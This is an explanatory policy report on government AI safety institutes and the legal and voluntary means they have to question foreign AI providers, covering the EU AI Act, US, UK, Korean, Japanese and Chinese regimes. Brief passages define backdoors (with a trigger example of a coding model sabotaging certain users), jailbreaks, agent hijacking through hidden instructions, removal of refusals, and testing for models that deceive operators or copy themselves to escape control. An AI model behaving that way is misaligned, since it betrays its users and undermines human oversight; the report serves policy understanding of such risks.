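# What government AI safety institutes should ask foreign AI model providers

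## The bodies that assess foreign models and what they assess

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, usually without any power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Other governments followed, and some of the institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names.

Providers are the companies that develop the models and make them available as a service or a download. Most of the leading ones are American or Chinese, so most institutes mainly assess foreign providers, meaning those outside the assessing body's own jurisdiction. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is foreign to the United States and the United Kingdom. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, are foreign to the United Kingdom, Japan and China. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American owner, so either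 country could reasonably count it as foreign or domestic.

### What an institute does and what it leaves to others

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British institute, sets out three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, researching safety, and passing information between governments, companies and the public. The evaluations would test four aspects of a system that bear on safety: whether it could help with dangerous acts, such as cybercrime or making chemical weapons; how it might affect society, such as through manipulation or biased output; whether its own protections have weaknesses; and whether it has abilities that might let it escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

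The paper limits the role of the institute, which is not a regulator, will not declare any system safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions. The government also conceded that evaluations may not find everything a model can do. The institute's results therefore neither license a model nor, by themselves, take it off the market.

The EU AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission. It enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models, and can demand information and impose fines. A data protection authority enforces privacy law and can act against a chatbot without testing the model behind it. Italy's did so in January 2025, when it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

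The boundary between institutes and intelligence agencies is less clear. An institute does much of its work in the open and with the provider's knowledge, whereas intelligence agencies collect secrets and publish little. But the British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and the American one coordinates with the intelligence community. A provider that gives material to a foreign institute may reasonably wonder who else will read it.

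Institutes can test unreleased models mostly because providers allow it. This permission for an outside body to test a model before the public can use it is usually called pre-release access. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in the United States in May 2026. These allowed government testers to examine models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary. By then the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the protections weakened or removed. Such versions help testers learn what a determined attacker would get, since a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain detailed information about them.

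### Britain: from safety to security

The British body began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and then became the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. On 2 November 2023 the government made it permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

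In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The usual abbreviation, UK AISI, fits both names. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the risks the institute would focus on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse.

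Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. This is true of its work on weapons and cyberattacks, but rather less true of the rest. The 2023 paper included plans to test for biased output and discrimination, but in 2025 the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Some of the social research continued, including a large study of how conversational AI persuades people, published in *Science*.

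In July 2026 the UK government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, according to the government's *Machinery of Government changes*. In October, ministers promised an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute says it has over 100 technical staff.

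Its role abroad is growing too. At the start of December 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promised that it would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. If other governments accept the offer, a country with no testers of its own could have the UK institute assess a foreign model.

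### The United States: from safety to standards to "super intelligence"

The American centre has changed more, and in more ways. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023) announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the federal standards agency. The announcement, which did not mention adversaries, tasked the institute with developing standards for testing models, providing places to test them, and working with similar institutes in allied countries.

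In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept the voluntary agreements with developers and narrowed the focus to "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also gave CAISI the new jobs of assessing adversaries' AI systems and representing American interests abroad, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI is the natural partner for an institute in Seoul or Ottawa that wants to put hard questions to an American provider, but it also has instructions to protect that provider from such regulation.

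In late September 2026, Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order defines the new term as the same technology that federal law already calls AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center's published assessments carry the older name, CAISI.

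In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The following month, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics or the industry might now influence the centre's findings, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

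Congress had begun asking in August why the reports had stopped. Their end is a practical loss for anyone outside the United States, because the centre's public assessments of Chinese models were among the few by any government.

### Other countries, and China

At least seven other governments have set up or announced bodies of this kind. The table describes each as it stood at its launch. Given the changes in London and Washington, their names and parent departments are worth checking before writing to any of them.

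| Country | Body | Launched or announced | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Federal industry department |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
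| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | A network of research institutions under the government's IndiaAI Mission |
| France | INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security | January 2025 | A grouping of existing state bodies, including the cybersecurity agency |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | November 2025 | Federal industry department |

The Canadian institute also abbreviates its name to CAISI, so it is easily confused with the American centre. Most of these bodies belong to an international network that has run joint tests. Most have no frontier AI provider in their own country, so nearly all the models they could assess are foreign, and they have little leverage over the companies that make them.

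China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) examined it four months later in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. They found a coalition of existing Chinese institutions whose main function was to represent China in international discussions of AI, and which also advised the government. CnAISDA did not appear to have the structure to test frontier models itself.

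CnAISDA's influential leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. Singer and colleagues thought its claim to government backing was credible but its exact relationship with the government was unclear. So in mid-2025, a British or Japanese tester with doubts about a Chinese model could find well-connected people to talk to at CnAISDA, but could not expect it to have its own test results to share.

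### Two mandates side by side

Ten days after renaming the British institute, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that it would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He said American companies had led the way in taking security seriously, but Britain needed to scrutinise every model. The British mandate thus covers models from any provider but narrowly limits what the testers look for.

The American centre's duties differ according to where a model comes from. It is to assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary" systems, the adoption of "foreign" systems, and the security flaws and malign foreign influence that might come with using adversaries' systems. The last duty includes looking for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has put into a model and that appear only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a coding model might write sound software for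 everyone except users whose files mention a certain ministry.

Read literally, the list does not specifically require the centre to search a system from Mistral for backdoors, because Mistral is French and France is hardly an adversary. The centre would still study the system's adoption, because it is foreign. The list does not specifically require a search of American systems for backdoors either. Lutnick's announcement referred more broadly to finding threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", and the mandate does not forbid wider testing. But searching only Chinese models for hidden behaviour cannot show whether other models have less of it, which is one reason equal treatment is in dispute.

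The two mandates also differ on what a model says about politics. If a Chinese model repeats its government's position on Taiwan, that is plausibly malign foreign influence, which is squarely within the American centre's remit. Kyle told Parliament that the British institute's work does not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, so the same answers would probably fall to another British body. The two institutes could therefore both assess the same model competently and report quite different concerns.

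### One provider, two sets of concerns

How a model reaches its users also matters. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and whoever holds them can run the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as those DeepSeek publishes. Users can access a closed model, such as the main ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, only through the provider's own or licensed services.

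A hosted service is an app or programming interface that sends users' prompts to computers run by the provider or a partner. Self-hosting means running downloaded weights on one's own or rented computers, so prompts need not reach the provider.

Safeguards are protections against misuse, and they come in two layers. Providers train model-level safeguards into the weights, so that the model refuses certain requests. System-level safeguards are the protections around the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for suspicious use, and bans on abusive accounts. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards are meant to block. Anyone who downloads the weights gets only the model-level safeguards, and can often remove even those with a little further training.

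If an official pastes a draft contract into the DeepSeek app, the text goes to the company's servers, which were in China according to its early 2025 privacy policy. This raises concerns about who can read the draft, how long the company keeps it, and which government could order the company to hand it over. DeepSeek can also change the model behind the app at any time, so last month's test results may not apply to the current model.

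If the official's ministry instead downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers, with its network set up properly, the contract never leaves the building and DeepSeek cannot alter the copy. Training may still have given the model a political slant, weak refusals or, conceivably, a backdoor. If the ministry uses the model as an agent that reads email and takes actions by itself, there is also a risk of agent hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads to make it work for the attacker. The ministry also has to supply its own filters and monitoring.

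The download also creates a danger to the public, because criminals can get the same weights and nobody can recall them. The size of that danger depends on how capable the open models are. The AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

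An institute can study downloaded weights without asking anyone. NIST records that CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. But testing the weights cannot show what the company does with the prompts people type into its app. A parliamentary exchange from February 2025 shows how easily people confuse a model's capabilities with the company's handling of data. The British government was asked what assessment it had made of the risk DeepSeek posed to national security. Vallance (2025), in *National Security*, replied for the government that the British institute tests the capabilities of advanced AI systems, wherever they come from. The reply gave no finding about DeepSeek, and a capability test would not have covered how the app handles data.

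In a common intermediate case, an American cloud company downloads DeepSeek's weights and rents out access to the model. Users' prompts then go to the American company, so it is the company to ask about how they are stored and who can see them, but only DeepSeek can explain how it trained the model.

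## Finding out what can be required and what can only be requested

Before drafting its questions, an institute has to find out who can oblige the provider to answer and what happens if the provider refuses. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can ask DeepSeek how it trained a model and could fine the company millions of euros if it doesn't answer. If the British institute asks the same question, DeepSeek can ignore it without consequence.

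That body is rarely the institute itself. It may be a domestic regulator, an EU office or an authority in the provider's home country, and there may be several. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviews more than 40 laws, rules and guidelines and finds that a single AI decision can breach several at once, each with its own penalties.

### The EU: binding questions for any company on its market

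The European Commission has the broadest powers over foreign providers. On 2 August 2026, its AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the EU's rules apply to any company that makes a model available in the EU, wherever the company is based. The model can be offered through an app, a programming interface, a cloud service or a download. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

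Under the EU AI Act, what a regulator can ask a provider for depends mostly on how much computation went into training the model. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that could spread across the EU. The Commission can also put a model trained with less computation in this class if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

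An institute usually needs the provider's count of training tokens (word fragments) to work out whether a model is over the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters active at each step, times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model with 50 billion active parameters takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 30 trillion tokens, just under the threshold, and 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 35 trillion, just over it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, but outsiders generally have to rely on the provider's word for the number of tokens.

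A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can still argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence. The European Commission (2025) does not accept a provider's safeguards as an argument against the classification.

The Commission publishes the Act article by article, with the amendments of July 2026. Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, inform the businesses that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 55, providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure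 from theft. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

Under Article 54 of the Act, a provider outside the EU generally needs an authorised representative inside it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, reproduces the article. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's reasoned requests. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The AI Office then has a warning, but no representative in the EU to contact until the provider appoints a new one.

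Article 91 is the main tool for asking questions. It lets the Commission demand the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission has to state its purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for bad answers. A question about how a Chinese model responds to prompts about Taiwan, for example, would need some connection to the duties in the Act.

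If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model and demand access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, as well as any level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the testers do. Few voluntary agreements are likely to go that far. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

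A provider that refuses information or access, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings and can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Under Article 93, the Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

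#### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets, one of which concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

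There is some confusion about how binding the AI Office's first requests to model providers were. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives their title as "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, as opposed to models, the AI Office can send a "simple" request that the recipient need not answer. But these requests went to model providers, and Article 91 requires them to supply the information. Failure to comply is a ground for a fine under Article 101, so a provider that treated the requests as optional would be taking a considerable risk.

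Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told reporters in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many recent incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

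The Commission may not be able to check the replies. Uuk also summarised an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments and has discussed them with OpenAI and Anthropic.

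An institute elsewhere in Europe cannot use these powers directly. A national authority responsible for enforcing the Act can ask the AI Office to request information on its behalf, if it needs the information for its own supervision. An institute without that status would have to persuade such an authority to ask. British or Japanese testers have even less access, because confidentiality rules protect the documents that providers hand over. They can read the published summaries of training content, but should not count on seeing the rest.

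#### Lighter duties for some open-weight models

The Act exempts some open-weight providers from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving information to businesses that build on the model, and appointing a representative. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

The conditions are stricter than the everyday use of "open" suggests. The provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A model does not qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or requires companies with very many users to sign a separate agreement. It also does not qualify if the provider charges for access, and the European Commission usually treats requiring users' personal data as charging.

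A systemic-risk model gets no exemption, however open its licence, so the compute estimate is especially important for Chinese open-weight models. The Commission can demand full technical documentation from the provider of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, but below that threshold it may be entitled to little more than a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

### South Korea, Japan and China

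South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires some foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative. A company without a Korean office must appoint one if its total annual revenue reaches 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), its revenue from AI services reaches 10 billion won, or it averages a million daily users in Korea. OpenAI clearly meets these criteria, but a small laboratory that gives its weights away may well not.

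The science ministry can demand documents and inspect a company if it suspects a breach, and can order the company to put things right. The duties on advanced-model safety apply only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, so some models that face the EU's full duties are exempt from Korea's. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is too small to change a large provider's behaviour, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The representative is probably more useful to the Korean institute than the fine, because officials have a named person in Seoul who has to deal with them.

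Japan chose not to include penalties in its AI Promotion Act of 2025. The Act tells the government to gather information about AI, study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Businesses have a duty to cooperate. A Japanese official can therefore cite a law when asking OpenAI a question, which a British official cannot do, but cannot threaten the company with a penalty if it refuses to answer.

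China's rules are much harsher on paper. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including foreign ones. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. During an inspection, regulators can ask for the source, scale and type of the training data, the rules for labelling it and an explanation of how the algorithm works. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks Chinese law.

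Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* explains that most of these duties fall on providers rather than on the businesses that use their tools. In practice, these duties give Beijing little power over the leading American companies, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models to the public in mainland China.

The Standard, citing The Information, reports in *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) sent officials to the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, to interview executives and staff. The regulator was investigating accusations that the companies had routed users' prompts to Anthropic's Claude, possibly leaking sensitive Chinese information to the United States. A foreign institute worried about the same prompts could only have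 written to the companies to ask about them.

### Britain and the United States: agreements, and an accord

The UK institute depends on agreements with providers. In July 2024 a new Labour government said it would seek to pass a law regulating the developers of the most powerful models, but ministers then repeatedly postponed the bill. The institute's best argument is that its testing is useful to the company, which works well enough, but only with providers that want their models tested.

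Another British body, the communications regulator Ofcom, has the legal power to demand information from at least some chatbot services under the Online Safety Act 2023, including foreign ones with many British users. It can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But the Act is about illegal and harmful content online, so Ofcom could hardly use it to find out how good a model is at hacking.

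In the United States, CAISI cannot demand a model from anyone either. Its May 2026 testing agreements built on earlier partnerships, which Edwards reported had been renegotiated to match Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described a sharp change in an administration that had wanted rapid innovation without guardrails. But the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases, although early reviews might affect when and how a model came out.

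The White House then added to this with an executive order of 2 June 2026, which told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for working with the developers of "covered frontier models" (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others agreed to the arrangement at the White House in August. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Smaller laboratories objected to the secrecy, which also makes things harder for foreign institutes because they cannot see what Washington already asks of the companies they want to question.

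The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is at least public. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then checks it again, and both report to an independent committee of the board.

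The reports don't have to go to any government. The Accord names no official auditor and no single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. No one can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

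All six signatories are American companies, so the Accord gives the US government no leverage over DeepSeek or Mistral. It might be more useful to institutes outside the US. OpenAI has promised to work with an outside auditor, so it can expect a Canadian or Korean official to ask who the auditor is, what it had access to and whether the institute can read its report. OpenAI could lawfully refuse, but refusing would look rather bad.

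California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Bills in Congress would create federal powers, but none had become law by early December 2026.

Under a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, can also investigate and prohibit deals involving a company's information technology, but only if the company is tied to a foreign adversary. In 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. It could in principle do the same to a Chinese AI service, but not to a French one.

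### Leverage through buyers, app stores, hosts and deployers

A government that cannot compel a provider may still have influence over a company the provider needs.

Public buyers can put an institute's questions into a tender without any new AI law. A provider that wants the contract has to answer, and a false answer may put it in breach. The United States has started to connect testing with purchasing. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports the evaluation of AI when the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, buys it for USAi, a platform for government staff.

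The method works only on companies that want to sell. An agency can download an open-weight model without buying it, so it may never deal with the provider. A ban also removes this leverage. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government devices in February 2025. That may well have been sensible, but a company with no hope of a contract has no commercial reason to fill in the buyer's questionnaire.

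**App stores** can cut a provider off from many of its users. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content, after failing to get the company to comply with EU privacy law. British courts can order app stores to restrict a service under the Online Safety Act. Removing an app can penalize a provider for not answering questions, but the stores can't supply the answers, because Apple knows no more than anyone else about DeepSeek's training data. Removal also leaves the provider's website and model weights available.

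**Cloud hosts** are better placed to answer questions, but only about their own part, such as which version of a model they run and which filters they have added. A host probably has a local office and local customers, so it has more to lose by refusing. But many of the biggest hosts are American, so outside the United States the host is often a foreign company too.

**Local deployers** (businesses and agencies that use a model) can sometimes get information that an institute cannot. In the EU, a company that builds a product on someone else's model is entitled to documentation from the provider, unless the open-source exemption applies. Providers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to supply it within 14 days of a request, as Kyrychenko and colleagues note. If the documents do not arrive, the company can complain to the European Commission through a channel the Commission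 opened in July 2026 (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

An institute with no legal powers could ask such a company which documents it has received. The company may not be free to share them all, but it can at least confirm whether they exist.

### A provider with no local office and public weights

Suppose a company in Shenzhen trains a capable model and puts the weights on Hugging Face, an American download site. The company runs no app and has no staff or bank account outside China. An institute wants to know what was in the training data and whether anyone tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks.

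The company has probably placed the model on the EU market by uploading it. The European Commission counts the first upload to a public repository for download in the EU as placement on the market, and treats the developer, not the hosting site, as the provider. The release must be part of a commercial activity, so a student's weekend project might fall outside the rules.

The licence and the training compute then determine what the Commission can require. If the model is below the systemic-risk threshold and the licence is genuinely open, the company must have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training content. These would partly answer the first question but not the second. If the model is above the threshold, the company must also provide test results, report incidents and appoint a representative in the EU.

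The Commission can send its request to Shenzhen either way. If it gets no reply, it can impose a fine, but collecting it from a company with no European assets would be difficult. It could also seek the model's withdrawal. Hugging Face could then take the files down and cloud companies could stop offering the model, but everyone who had already downloaded it would still have it.

The company might try to avoid these obligations by excluding the EU in its licence. Tencent has released several of its Hunyuan models under terms that exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. If the exclusion is clear and a European business builds the model into a product anyway, that business becomes the provider under the guidelines. The Commission can easily reach the business, but the business had no part in training the model and may be unable to answer any questions about the training.

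Under the Commission's rough test, a business that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet this threshold. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute, so someone who did this and uploaded the result would probably not become its provider, even though the new version might be much more dangerous.

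Governments outside the EU generally have less legal power over the provider. South Korea could require the company to appoint a representative if its worldwide revenue were high enough, but downloads alone might not count as Korean sales or users. Japan could invoke a duty to cooperate, though there is no penalty for breaching it, and Britain could only make a request. The US Commerce Department could investigate American companies' dealings with the provider and perhaps prohibit some of them, but a free download involves few such dealings. The CAC could send officials to the provider's office, but it would be pursuing China's concerns and might not share what it learned.

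So the company could well say nothing, and most institutes would have to rely on what they can learn without its answers. They can question the cloud companies that serve the model and the agencies that run it. They can also download the weights and test for the cyber abilities themselves. Finding out about the training data is harder, since no host or deployer knows what went into it.

| Body | Power | Sanction | Reach abroad |
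|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission (AI Office) | Demand documents and information; evaluate models, with access to weights and code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; market restriction, withdrawal or recall | Any provider with a model on the EU market; lighter duties for some open-weight models |
| South Korea's science ministry | Demand documents, inspect, order corrections | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period of at least a year | Foreign companies serving Korea; representative required only above revenue or user thresholds |
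| Japan's national government | Gather information, give guidance | None under the AI Promotion Act | Can ask foreign companies to cooperate |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Security assessments, algorithm registration, inspections | Penalties under Chinese law; blocking of foreign services | Services offered to the public in mainland China |
| UK AISI | Voluntary agreements | None | Any provider that agrees |
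| Ofcom (UK) | Demand information from online services within its remit | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher; court orders restricting access | Foreign services with many British users; content risks only |
| CAISI (US) | Voluntary agreements; support for federal purchasing | None | Any provider that agrees; can test public weights without consent |
| US Commerce Department | Investigate and prohibit technology deals | Bans and penalties | Companies tied to foreign adversaries, not those of allies |

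## Choosing the questions and deciding who gets them

Governments and international bodies have already written several sets of questions for AI providers, and many of the leading companies have promised to answer at least one of them. Reusing the wording saves an institute work, and a company that has already written an answer has little excuse for not sending it.

### The EU's form and report

The EU's two documents are the most detailed. They are part of its code of practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

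The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* covers the basic facts about a model. Providers tick boxes for the sources of their data, such as web crawling, users' data and synthetic data. They also describe how they selected and filtered the data, the main stages of training, and what they optimised the model for. The recommended lengths of the written answers add up to about 3,000 words, which is not much to ask of a company that trains frontier models, and nearly half of those words are about data.

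In one field, the provider names any earlier model it modified. This would help with a model like Composer 2, which Cursor, an American coding tool, built on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. An institute that sorted its questions by the provider's nationality would treat Composer 2 as simply American.

Businesses that build on a model should get their version of the form without asking, while the AI Office and national authorities have to request theirs. The AI Office sees the number of training tokens to two significant figures, but national authorities see it to only one. A model with 50 billion active parameters would be below the EU's systemic-risk threshold if it were trained on 30 trillion tokens and above it if it were trained on 34 trillion. A national authority would see 3 × 10¹³ in both cases, so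 it could not use the token count to check the provider's own compute figure.

The Safety and Security Model Report is only for the most capable models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have to write one. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the provider explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what would undermine that judgement. It supplies the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, and describes its safeguards, their limitations and the attackers its security is meant to stop. It also explains how it intends the model to behave, including the topics the model should refuse. A Chinese provider that answered honestly would presumably include some political topics.

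Signatories also promise to report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, as the regulatory news service MLex (2025) noted.

The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except those that a signatory's national security laws require. Some American companies now let their own government test models in classified settings, so under this exception the copy that goes to Brussels might omit the most worrying result of such a test. An institute that receives any version of the report should ask whether the company has removed anything, and under which country's law.

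The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. Meta and the major Chinese developers have not signed, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that haven't signed must show in some other way that they comply with the EU AI Act.

An institute in London or Tokyo can ask the provider for a copy of what it wrote, since the EU's confidentiality rules bind officials and generally leave the provider free to share it.

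### The Hiroshima reports and the Seoul promises

The G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, has a lighter set of questions. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs it as part of the Hiroshima process, which Japan started in 2023. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version, which distinguishes between organisations that develop models, build applications or use them. More than 50 organisations have pledged to fill it in, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, the Paris metro operator and a preparatory school, but no major Chinese developer.

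The OECD publishes every report in full, so anyone can read them without writing to the company. But the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that its staff check only that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that the links work, and don't verify the substance of the answers. An organisation can lose its listing for inaccurate answers, but someone else would first have to notice them. The reports are therefore useful for preparing for a first meeting, but they are weak evidence for any other purpose.

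Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a May 2024 summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. An institute can easily turn these commitments into questions. The companies agreed to test their models for severe risks, define the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, publish their plans for staying below those thresholds and report on their progress. They also agreed to share more sensitive details with trusted parties, such as their home governments. That wording is of little use to a foreign institute, which has to persuade the company that it is a trusted party too.

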